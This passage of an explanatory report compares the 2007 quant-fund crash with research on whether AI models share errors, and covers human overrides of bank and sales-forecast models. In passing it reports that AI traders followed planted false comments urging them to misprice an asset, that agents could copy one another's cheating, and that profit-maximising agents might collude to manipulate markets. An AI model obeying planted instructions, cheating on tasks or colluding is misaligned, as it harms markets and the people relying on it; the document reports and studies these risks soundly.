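| Thursday 9 | −3.0% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | 0.0% | +5.9% | +23.7% |

The strategy lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday while the market rose. With 8:1 leverage, it lost more than a quarter of its capital in three days. Real funds also lost heavily. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, that Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20%, and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Viniar's remark about 25 standard deviations referred to these losses.

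The rebound on Friday came too late for funds that had already cut their positions. Suppose a fund had $100 million of capital on Tuesday morning and leverage of 8:1. If it kept the same positions all week, it would have had about $73 million on Thursday evening and $96 million on Friday evening. If it halved its positions on Thursday evening, it would have finished Friday with $84 million. Halving them was sensible for a fund that might not survive another day like Thursday, but funds that did so earlier in the week added to the selling.

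Khandani and Lo's explanation is that at least one large market-neutral fund or bank trading desk closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps because its owner had lost money on mortgages and needed cash. Shares are much easier to sell than mortgage securities. The fund or desk had to sell the attractive shares it held and buy back the unattractive ones it had shorted. These trades pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds then cut their own positions.

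Quantitative funds had similar holdings because they searched the same historical data and found many of the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to outperform. Many also bought their risk software from the same few suppliers, including MSCI Barra and Northfield. A fund could look well diversified because it held hundreds of different shares, even though most of its competitors held the same ones.

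### Evidence for a hidden sale

In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to look for signs of the sale. They simulated portfolios based on five well-known measures, three for finding shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value, earnings or cash flow, and two for finding shares with rising prices or earnings.

The portfolios of cheap shares had been losing value since the start of July. Trading records suggest a burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 am, and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 pm. From 8 August, market-makers, traders who profit by standing ready to buy and sell, seem to have withdrawn some of their money, so any later selling would have moved prices further.

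Trading volume supports the explanation. If funds were closing positions based on the five measures, shares that scored very high or very low on them should have changed hands unusually often. In early August the measures explained more than 10% of the differences in trading volume among shares, up from less than 5% before July. The rebound also supports the explanation, because prices would not have recovered so quickly if bad news about the companies had caused the losses.

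This is still an inference, because Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades or their brokers' records and could not say who sold first or why. They warn that their hypotheses are tentative and may be wrong. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even those directly involved had seen all of it. The evidence for rapid selling of similar portfolios is strong, but the link to mortgage losses is based largely on timing.

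### From profit to survival

The August losses were far larger than the funds' past returns would have suggested. Danielsson (2024) argues in *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem* that such surprises are unavoidable because financial institutions change their goals in a crisis. A bank tries to make a profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day it tries to survive and will accept large losses to do so. It stops lending, hoards cash and sells what it can.

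The ratio is a rough figure. Danielsson bases it on a database in which a typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis once every 43 years. One day in 1,000 would be about 16 days of acute crisis in that time.

Such a switch is a severe form of concept drift. For example, a bank might normally buy $10 million of a bond whenever its price falls by 1%, but sell $500 million after the same fall in a crisis. A model fitted to normal days would predict that the bank will steady the market, when its selling would make the fall worse. VaR does not solve the problem, because a loss that occurs on one day in 100 is still mostly a feature of normal trading. Earlier crises don't help much either. According to a VoxEU column, each crisis is largely unique, so its data reveal little about the likelihood of the next.

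Institutions also have a strong reason to switch quickly, since the first to sell gets the best price. When the investment firm Archegos could not give its lenders the extra collateral they demanded in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley acted almost at once and mostly avoided losses. Nomura and Credit Suisse hesitated, and lost about $2 billion and $5.5 billion. Danielsson adds that regulation can make the switch more uniform, because if supervisors teach every bank to measure and respond to risk in the same way, a shock will lead them all to sell together, even though each is behaving prudently. He expects AI systems that manage banks' cash to shorten the process from days or weeks to minutes or hours, but he gives no data on how widely banks use them.

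Supervisors can still learn something in calm times, because they can measure heavy borrowing and dependence on easily available cash, which Danielsson names as the underlying causes of crises. These measurements can show how badly a group of firms would suffer if they all had to sell, but not when that will happen. Before August 2007, a supervisor with access to the funds' accounts could have seen their leverage and their overlapping positions. A risk model based on each fund's daily returns could not have shown the overlap.

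### Different models, same losses

Firms can fail together without having similar models. Khandani and Lo imagine funds that buy shares with odd-numbered identification codes and short those with even-numbered ones. This strategy involves no forecast, but if it became popular and one large fund had to sell quickly, all the others would still lose money. They also compare August 2007 to older collapses, including the Dutch tulip bulb collapse of 1637, when nobody had a risk model.

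Borrowing can spread losses between firms with different investments. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its bonds, and other risky bonds fell in value. Lenders demanded more collateral from Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a heavily indebted hedge fund, which then had to sell assets while prices were falling. Khandani and Lo describe almost the same sequence at the Bear Stearns mortgage funds in 2007, although those funds held different assets.

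The simulated share strategy was largely unharmed in August 1998. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms held both bonds and market-neutral share portfolios then than in 2007, that less money was in such portfolios, and that the funds borrowed less. All of these differences could have arisen without the funds' models becoming more alike.

Funds with different methods lost money together on Thursday 22 October 2026. Funds whose managers pick shares by judgement fell by 1.4% on average, and funds that follow systematic rules fell by 1.3%. Multi-strategy funds, which divide their money among many teams to spread the risk, fell by 1.9%. It was the first day since the Covid pandemic on which all three groups lost more than 1%. These Goldman Sachs figures appeared in *对冲基金三大股票策略首次同日跌超1% 多策略平台下跌1.9%* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

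Three days earlier, HedgeCo's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) had reported that the three groups had each fallen more than 0.8% on the same day three times that year, most recently on 15 October. According to Goldman Sachs, this had not happened between the pandemic and the end of 2025. The investment manager Bruno Schneller attributed the falls to much of the industry "trading the same underlying theme", namely AI shares.

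These losses were much smaller than those of 2007, and a common shock may account for part of them. South Korea's main share index fell by more than 7% on 15 October, so some funds would have lost money even if few others had shared their positions. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* attributed the losses to geopolitical shocks and turbulent credit markets as well as crowded positions in technology shares. But the episode shows that funds can use different methods to choose investments and still end up with the same ones.

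Similar models mattered in August 2007, since the losses fell almost entirely on quantitative funds. A fund's losses also depended on its leverage. With the same model and positions, a fund leveraged 2:1 would have lost about 7% by Thursday evening and could probably have waited for the rebound. A fund leveraged 8:1 would have lost 27%, and its lenders might not have let it wait.

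## Whether AI models make the same errors at the same time

The quantitative funds of August 2007 had searched the same data and arrived at many of the same trades. Language model developers also train their models on much of the same text, and a few of them supply most users. If their models share blind spots, an unfamiliar event could lead them to mislead all of those users at once, and a second chatbot would be a poor check on the first. Researchers have tried to measure how similar the models' errors are, but the results depend heavily on how they define an error and what they compare it with.

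### When everyone adopts the better model

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that when several decision-makers switch to one shared algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement each of them used before. This can happen even without a shock.

In a hypothetical example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same three applicants, one of whom is excellent. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's interviewers rank the excellent applicant first 50% of the time and otherwise rank the three at random. A screening program ranks that applicant first 70% of the time and otherwise ranks the three at random, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

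| Who ranks the applicants | Chance that firm A hires the excellent one | Chance that firm B does | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewers at both firms | 45.8% | 45.8% | 91.7% |
| Program at A, interviewers at B | 54.2% | 40.8% | 95.0% |
| Program at both firms | 45.0% | 45.0% | 90.0% |

Each firm does better by adopting the program, whatever the other does. But if both adopt it, both are slightly worse off than if neither had. If the program ranks an excellent applicant last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second set of interviewers might have noticed them.

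The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the program is right more than 75% of the time. A shared model therefore does harm only if its extra accuracy doesn't make up for the lost second opinion. Applying the theory to AI requires knowing how often different models make the same mistakes and how accurate they are.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because they are both right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a larger collection, with 349 models and questions that mostly had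 ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Those chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose that, of the models that get a question wrong, 70% choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the third. Two of these models would then choose the same wrong option 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time, even if they had nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so part of the agreement comes from the questions.

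Some pairs of models agree much more than others, and questions with tempting wrong answers do not easily explain why. In the larger collection, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same underlying architecture about 8 points more often. In the smaller collection, one model from Google and one from the software company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions. On those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so comparing their answers would almost never have revealed the errors. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

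Shared errors also make it harder for one AI model to check another. Developers often save time by having a model grade other models' answers. When Kim and colleagues tried this, each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

### Forecasts measured against the same outcome

Forecasts are closer than exam questions to what people need from a model in an unprecedented event, because exam questions have fixed answers, many of which appear in the training data. Spiro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Spiro defined a model's error as its stated probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two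 models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for averaging similar models, three models with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single oracle, but the correlation overstates how alike they are. Every error contains the outcome, which is the same for all the models. If two forecasters' probabilities p are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes o, and vary equally widely, the correlation between their errors is

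Var(o) ÷ (Var(o) + Var(p))

where Var is the variance. Suppose half of the events happen, so Var(o) is 0.25, and both forecasters write down random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, so Var(p) is 0.04. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ 0.29 = 0.86. That is higher than for any pair of models that Spiro tested, although the two forecasters share nothing except the questions.

The same problem arises with good forecasters. Two people who always state the true probability are forecasting as well as possible, but their errors in this sense have a correlation of 1 because they come only from luck, which is the same for both. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those figures come from separate research on human crowds. A fairer test would calculate the same statistic for individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

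The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Luck in the outcomes would rarely move an average over 568 questions by more than about four points. The correlation does not reflect this bias, because calculating a correlation first subtracts the averages.

People may already have had some of the same biases. On technology questions, the models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points on average, and so did Metaculus's human forecasters on the 16 such questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on five broad topics, some with few questions. If it is real, a chatbot may repeat a forecaster's own bias while seeming to be an independent source.

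Spiro also used 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared to check whether human forecasts then moved towards the models' answers. They did, but no more than one would expect from people learning about the true outcome. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

### Whether better models err more alike

Progress in AI could reduce or worsen the problem of monoculture, because more accurate models make fewer errors but the errors that remain may be more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate pairs of models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for whether the same company made them and, where the data permitted, whether their designs were similar.

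Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for the same tendency in trading decisions. They split each model's action into two parts:

action = λ × (true value − price) + r

The first part moves the price towards what the asset is worth, and λ measures how strongly the model responds to the gap between the two. The remainder r covers everything else, such as a reaction to a recent price trend. As with averaged forecasts, only the unrelated parts of the traders' remainders cancel out.

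Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, varying the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario, removed the part explained by the gap, and correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation rose with the pair's average general ability. Ability and a shared provider together explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs when the researchers measured ability by a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 48% when they used people's votes on chatbot answers. Sharing a provider made no significant difference by itself.

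The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. That implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between models, so averaging even a thousand of them would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

The link with ability is less certain than the statistics suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and one unusual model could produce much of the trend. For example, a very weak model might answer so erratically that its answers would not correlate with any other model's. Ross and colleagues count seven models in their main text but list eight in an appendix, including a small Llama model that scores far below the others on one of the two measures of ability.

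The finding about providers is weaker still. The eight listed models come from four companies, two from each, so any seven of them include only three pairs with the same provider. That is too few to show that a shared provider is unimportant, and Kim and colleagues found that it had an effect when they studied 349 models. Ross and colleagues argue that buying models from more companies would not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. They may be right, since Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy matters across companies, but Ross and colleagues' data offer little support for ignoring the provider.

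Some of the remaining correlation may reflect good judgement that capable models share, rather than mistakes. The models could see price trends and analysts' views, and a sensible trader might respond to both. Ross and colleagues accept that some of these reactions could be well reasoned.

### Similar models in a job market

Kim and colleagues tested the effects of similar judgements, good or bad, in a simulated job market. They had 20 models score 60 real résumés for 30 jobs. In the first simulation, every firm offered the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people and leave out the other 75%.

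Some of those 20% were probably unsuitable for the job, and the models would have been right to agree about them. A second simulation therefore compared the results with people's ratings of the applicants. Each firm could hire one person, and each applicant could accept one job. Among the markets where firms used AI, employers did worst when they all shared one model, as the theory predicts, because the best applicants were less likely to find work.

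Employers did best when they used the latest models from five companies, although these models were more alike than models chosen at random. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety, much as a good enough screening program would benefit both firms in the hypothetical example.

The shared model also had advantages for applicants. Those it favoured received offers from many firms and could choose the job they liked most. It also made the number of applications matter less. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one raised an applicant's chance of being hired about sevenfold when firms chose at random, but only about twofold when they all used the same model. An average for the whole market can hide the fact that monoculture helped some applicants and shut others out.

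### AI traders and false commentary

Ross and colleagues also let AI models trade against one another, because trades move prices, which can turn similar decisions into a larger error. Their market has one asset and runs for 100 rounds. The asset is worth 100 at first, jumps to 120 after a third of the rounds and falls to 90 after two-thirds. The AI traders see a noisy estimate of this value, while the other traders buy and sell at random. The price rises after a round in which traders buy more than they sell, and falls after one in which they sell more than they buy.

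The average distance between the price and the true value in this market fell steadily as AI traders replaced the random traders. In markets with only AI traders, it was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini model did best because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong. The models agreed in this case because they were right, and their agreement corrected the price faster.

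The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. Suppose the estimate is 120 and the price is 100. A trader who trusts the estimate buys. A trader who believes the comments thinks the asset is worth 92 to 96 and sells, which pushes the price further from 120. With only AI traders, the price's average distance from the true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for the Gemini model. When the eight comments were mixed and vague, every order from all three models moved the price in the right direction.

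The comments misinformed the traders and also instructed them to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures obedience. It would be stronger evidence of a shared misjudgement if the traders had formed the same wrong belief through their own reasoning.

The comparison also favors the random traders, who cannot read the comments and so cannot be misled by them. Human traders who received the same eight comments, and no other news, might have done as badly as the models. Each market contained copies of only one model, so the experiment cannot show whether a mixture of models would have limited the damage, although all three were vulnerable when Ross and colleagues tested them separately.

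The experiment does show why adding traders gives no protection when they all rely on the same false information, just as rating more mortgages could not correct the rating agencies' assumption about house prices.

### Agents that do not follow the crowd

Traders can also make the same trades because they copy one another. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London had traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see earlier trades and received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. A trader who ignores the clue and follows the majority is herding.

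Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In one version of the game, where following one's own clue is always best, the models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, where the price adjusts slowly and following the crowd sometimes pays, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models disregarded their clues in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did disregard a clue, they traded against the crowd.

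This is good evidence against the common fear that AI traders will simply imitate each other. But in the second version, the models missed chances to profit by following others. Once Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was the best choice, the models herded in 47% of decisions and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Firms that train AI agents to maximise profit could therefore remove some of the caution that the original models showed.

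Models can make the same mistake without copying one another. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, the models valued the asset from their own clue and ignored what earlier trades revealed. In one game, the price had fallen from 50 to about 15.5 after four sales in a row, which suggested that the asset was worthless. An agent said it would buy even after a bad clue, because a 30% chance of 100 is worth 30. Two agents in that round made the same choice. Hansen and Lee say they did not study monoculture, and low herding in their experiment does not rule it out.

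One variation came close to testing it. The clues normally had neutral colours, white for good news and blue for bad. The researchers changed them to red for good news and green for bad, the reverse of the usual meaning in Western markets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, although the instructions explained the colours. Amazon's Nova Pro mostly chose correctly, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. If all the traders in a market had been copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would all have chosen wrongly, while in a mixture of these models some would have chosen correctly.

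The reversed colours resemble a small case of concept drift, since a familiar signal changed meaning. They also show that using a variety of models can help in an unfamiliar situation, at least when one model has a weakness the others lack.

### Copies that disagree

In a bank run, depositors have to decide at about the same time whether to withdraw, and each has to guess what the others will do. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates a similar run on an investment fund. Thirty of the fund's 50 investors can either withdraw now and receive 1, or stay and receive a later payment. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so each withdrawal reduces what remains for the others.

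If the fund will pay 1.2 when all 30 investors stay, each is better off staying as long as the others do. But if the other 29 withdraw, an investor who stays gets only about 0.79 and would do better to withdraw too. Either outcome can happen because investors expect it.

The researchers compared copies of the language model DeepSeek R1 with simple learning agents, which start with no knowledge, try both withdrawing from a fund and staying in it over 500,000 rounds, and learn which pays better. Such trial-and-error learning is already common in automated trading. The simple agents all withdrew when the fund's prospects were below a certain level and all stayed when prospects were above it. The language models split when the right choice depended on what others would do. Some copies expected others to leave and some expected them to stay, even though they had the same instructions and the researchers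 had set their randomness to zero.

The simple agents also withdrew too often in a version where the fund might pay nothing at all, even when staying was better on average. After a few bad results they tended to withdraw, so they had fewer chances to learn that staying usually paid. The language models calculated the average payment and behaved much as before.

Identical models therefore need not behave identically, but their disagreement depended on the setup. In another version, each investor received a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the fund's prospects instead of the exact figure. This gave the language models a common way to reason about what others would do, and they adopted much the same rule for withdrawing. Copies that disagree in one situation may act together in another, so a test in a single setting is weak evidence of how a market full of them would behave. Anand and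 colleagues used only DeepSeek R1 for the language-model investors, and other models might respond differently.

### Errors that spread between agents

AI agents that communicate could also pass errors to one another. One agent might state a falsehood that others repeat, or cheat on a task in a way that others copy.

This is contagion, which requires contact between agents. Agents can also share an error without contact. Copies of Claude 3.5, for example, would have misread the red and green clues even if each had been alone. One can tell the two apart by repeating the task with the agents separated. If the error disappears, it came from contact, and limiting what agents see of each other's work should help. Separation would not fix a weakness that every copy already has.

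Contagion can still be worse in a monoculture. If agents run on the same model, a bad example that influences one is likely to influence the rest. A way of cheating or a false belief that began with a single agent could spread through the group, even if none of the others would have adopted it independently.

### Shared judgement and shared suppliers

On 16 November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that growing reliance on AI in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour and disrupt markets, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) adds that he was concerned about traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data. He also warned that AI agents could move customers' deposits faster than banks can respond.

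Barr had raised the possibility of herding in February 2025, as Fitzgerald (2025) reported in *Top Fed official says AI's short-term potential is overhyped*. He also suggested then that agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation. Such collusion can be profitable for the agents, whereas a shared misjudgement loses money for everyone who makes it.

Reuters also reports that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest *Financial Stability Report* named AI as an important risk to the financial system. Their concerns included cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint, so the figure does not show that 87% worry about similar models.

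The ECB's main concern, in research published on 18 November, was that banks and asset managers rely on a few AI providers. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports the ECB's finding that these firms could face the same risks even if they use AI for different tasks, such as credit scoring and portfolio management. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) treats heavy reliance on a small cluster of providers as an operational risk, alongside cyber threats. An earlier ECB article, *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes this kind of risk from the risk that widespread use of AI makes markets move together.

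If a provider's computers fail, every bank that depends on them loses the service at once, whatever it uses the service for. Staff will probably notice within minutes, and a contract with a second provider solves the problem if the two do not use the same data centres. When models share a misjudgement, the service keeps working and the answers look normal. A second provider's model may give the same wrong answer, which users could take as confirmation.

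Outages and shared misjudgements also affect a market differently. In an outage, AI traders stop placing orders, which leaves fewer buyers and sellers, much as market-makers seem to have pulled back in August 2007. When AI traders share a misjudgement, many of them place orders on the same side at once.

Supervisors can estimate the danger of an outage by asking firms which providers they use. Estimating the danger of a shared misjudgement requires giving many models the same cases and comparing their mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend that organisations that rank AI models do this routinely, since they already give all the models the same questions. But models that make different mistakes on exam questions may still make the same ones in a crisis, so the cases should also include events unlike any in the training data.

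## When people overrode financial models, and whether it helped

When government aid broke the usual link between unemployment and missed payments in 2020, many banks kept running their credit models but changed the results by hand. These changes were overrides, meaning human decisions that replace or change a model's output. Human review is also a common proposal for keeping AI systems under control, and business forecasting is one of the few fields where researchers have measured how often it improves on a model's output. Across more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies, managers made forecasts more accurate when they lowered them but, on average, less accurate when they raised them.

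### How an override works

Someone has to suspect that a model is wrong before overriding it. The most direct evidence is the outcome, but a mortgage lender may wait two years for it. A manager may also know about something the model has no input for, such as next month's price cut. Or the inputs may have moved outside the range of the data the model was built on.

In *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*, a letter from the Bank of England to banks' finance chiefs, Bailey (2025) recommends that banks routinely check whether economic conditions are still within each model's "operating boundaries". A bank sets these boundaries to mark the range of conditions in which it expects the model to be reliable. If the model's data cover only years of low inflation, for example, the bank checks whether current and forecast inflation are still within that range. Some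 banks had no such checks and no plans to introduce them.

Operating boundaries could have raised an alarm in the spring of 2020, when US unemployment soared. They would have been less useful in 2006, when borrowers' credit scores looked normal but lenders were checking everything else less carefully.

Once someone suspects a problem, a person or committee with the authority to act has to decide what to change.

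| Kind of override | Example | What the firm can learn later |
|---|---|---|
| One case | A loan officer approves an applicant whom the model rejected | Whether that applicant repays |
| Overlay | A bank adds €16 million to the modelled losses on a group of loans | Whether losses were closer to the higher figure |
| Threshold | A lender raises its minimum credit score from 600 to 640 | How the remaining borrowers perform, but not those it now rejects |
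| Switching off | Staff take over all lending decisions | How the model would have done, if it keeps running in the background |

A single outcome rarely shows whether an override was right. If a loan officer approves an applicant with a 20% modelled chance of default and that person repays, the model may still have been correct. But if officers approve 200 such applicants and only 16 default, when the model implied 40, the officers almost certainly knew something that was not in the model.

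When loan officers reject applicants whom the model would have accepted, the lender can't check whether the override helped unless it approves a few of these applicants at random and accepts some extra defaults.

Sales forecasts are easier to check because the company eventually learns how much it sold. It can compare the errors of the two forecasts:

change in error = (|final forecast − actual| − |model's forecast − actual|) ÷ actual

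Suppose the model forecasts sales of 600 units, a manager raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The override increases the error from 20 units to 70, a change of 50 ÷ 580, or about 9% of sales. A positive change means the override made the forecast less accurate. The company can calculate this only if it saved the model's original forecast.

### How banks add to their modelled losses

Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, banks must set money aside for loan losses they expect as well as those that have already occurred. A simple version of the calculation is

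expected loss = amount owed × probability of default × share lost after a default

Suppose a bank has lent €2,000 million to manufacturers. Its model gives each a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank expects to lose 40% of any loan that defaults. The expected loss is €2,000 million × 2% × 40% = €16 million.

Energy prices then rise far above anything in the model's data. The bank's analysts estimate from the borrowers' accounts that the heaviest energy users, who together owe €500 million, now have a 10% chance of default. That adds €500 million × (10% − 2%) × 40% = €16 million. The bank leaves the model unchanged and adds this amount as an overlay, so its provision doubles to €32 million. It could instead have changed the default probabilities inside the model, which supervisors call an in-model adjustment.

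The fullest account of the practice is the ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024). The ECB questioned 51 banks, almost half of those it supervises directly, in late 2022 and again a year later. It asked about risks for which models lacked historical data, such as energy shortages, inflation and geopolitical conflict. Overlays had become common during the pandemic, and at the end of 2023 they still accounted for roughly a quarter of the money banks had set aside against loans not in default. The share varied widely between banks and showed no downward trend.

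By the time of Bailey's letter in September 2025, banks in Britain had generally reduced their overlays for borrowers struggling with inflation and refinancing, partly because these pressures had already affected many customers.

The accuracy of the overlays is much harder to establish. The ECB examined how large they were and how banks calculated them, but it did not compare them with later losses. The largest banks later revised down their total provisions from the second quarter of 2020, but those totals can combine models' results with managers' changes, so they do not show which was too high. A low loss also does not prove that an overlay was a mistake, because a bank that sets aside €16 million for a one-in-four chance of losing €64 million will usually lose nothing.

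### What supervisors criticised

The ECB prefers overlays to the alternatives because it thinks that forcing a new risk into a statistical model without enough data damages the model, and that ignoring the risk is even worse. But it criticises how banks calculate overlays. A third of the banks lacked a sound process and relied too heavily on subjective judgement. Some used "umbrella" overlays, which cover many risks with one sum and make it impossible to tell later which estimate was wrong.

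Other banks claimed that their existing models covered the new risks through GDP forecasts. The ECB objected that a trade war might bankrupt companies that depend on exports while leaving GDP unchanged. A model based only on GDP would miss those losses.

The most serious fault concerned the standard's rule for loans that have become significantly riskier. A bank normally sets aside the loss it expects on a loan over the next year, but once the risk has risen significantly, it must cover the expected loss over the loan's remaining life. Suppose the energy-intensive manufacturers have a 25% chance of defaulting before their loans end. The provision for them should then be €500 million × 25% × 40% = €50 million, and the total for all the manufacturers €62 million instead of €32 million. Only 49% of the banks let their adjustments even partly affect which loans they classified as significantly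 riskier. The others had judged a risk serious enough to raise their expected losses, but had not asked whether it made any loan significantly riskier.

The ECB also found that more profitable banks had larger overlays relative to their lending, while the losses their models predicted had no such link with profit. The ECB treats this pattern as a sign that banks were smoothing their earnings by setting aside extra money in good years and releasing it in bad ones. Riskier lending, which earns more interest, could also explain the pattern, but then the models' predicted losses should probably have risen with profits too.

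The ECB's job is to prevent bank failures, so it prefers banks to set aside more money. It found that banks with weak methods set aside less, and treated this as evidence that they had not set aside enough. That worry is sensible, but some of those banks may have had safer loans. Pressure from supervisors can also raise overlays without any new evidence about losses. The share of banks that set money aside for climate and environmental risks rose from 16% to 55% between the two questionnaires, after the ECB had told banks individually what it expected. In the UK, no bank had found an immediate material effect of climate risk on its expected losses, according to Bailey.

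The European Banking Authority and the Bank of England also raised this concern about overlays, within a few weeks of each other in late 2023, according to Risk.net's *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays*. Bailey now wants banks to monitor their results before and after such adjustments. This would provide the missing comparison, though some losses will take years to emerge.

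### Sixty thousand sales forecasts

The best systematic evidence on overrides comes from companies that make and sell ordinary goods. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer. Software produced a forecast for each product from its past sales. Staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production then met to review the forecasts and changed some of them.

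An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives detailed results. Staff changed 19% of the forecasts overall, but 92% at the food company. The errors below are percentages of actual sales. An adjustment went the wrong way if, for example, staff raised a forecast that was already too high.

| Forecasts that staff changed | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Wrong direction |
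|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

When the manufacturers' staff raised forecasts, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose by more than ten percentage points. So most of these changes were harmless or helpful, but a minority overshot badly. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to staff being too optimistic about promotions and other good news, while judging bad news more realistically.

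The study's error measure exaggerates the difference. If a product sells 100 units, a forecast of zero has an error of 100%, the largest possible for a forecast that is too low, but a forecast of 400 has an error of 300%. Averaging these percentages therefore penalizes raising forecasts more than lowering them. The last column avoids this problem, and it shows the manufacturers' two groups only six points apart. Optimism probably contributed, but less than the averages suggest.

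The retailer's results need a different correction. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, explain that its staff were often estimating how much stock would be enough to avoid running out, instead of the most likely sales. Such an estimate should be higher than actual sales most of the time. The staff still called it a forecast, so a colleague could easily have mistaken it for the most likely sales.

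Larger changes were more often in the right direction. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast, the direction was right in 55% of cases if the change was smaller than the median, and in 74% if it was larger. For lowered forecasts, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people need firm information before they risk a large change in front of senior managers, whereas many small changes only show that someone has looked at the forecast. They consider most small changes a waste of time.

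Across all the forecasts that the manufacturers' staff changed, the average error fell by only 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had banned upward changes, it would have fallen by about nine points, two and a half times as much, although few companies could plan for a promotion without ever raising a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin put the gain from such a ban at more than 20 points, but that is the average for lowered forecasts alone.

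Staff did not seem to learn from their mistakes. After they moved a manufacturer's forecast in the wrong direction, their next adjustment was also wrong 33% of the time, about the same as the 32% for all adjustments. When the next adjustment was upward, it was wrong 43% of the time.

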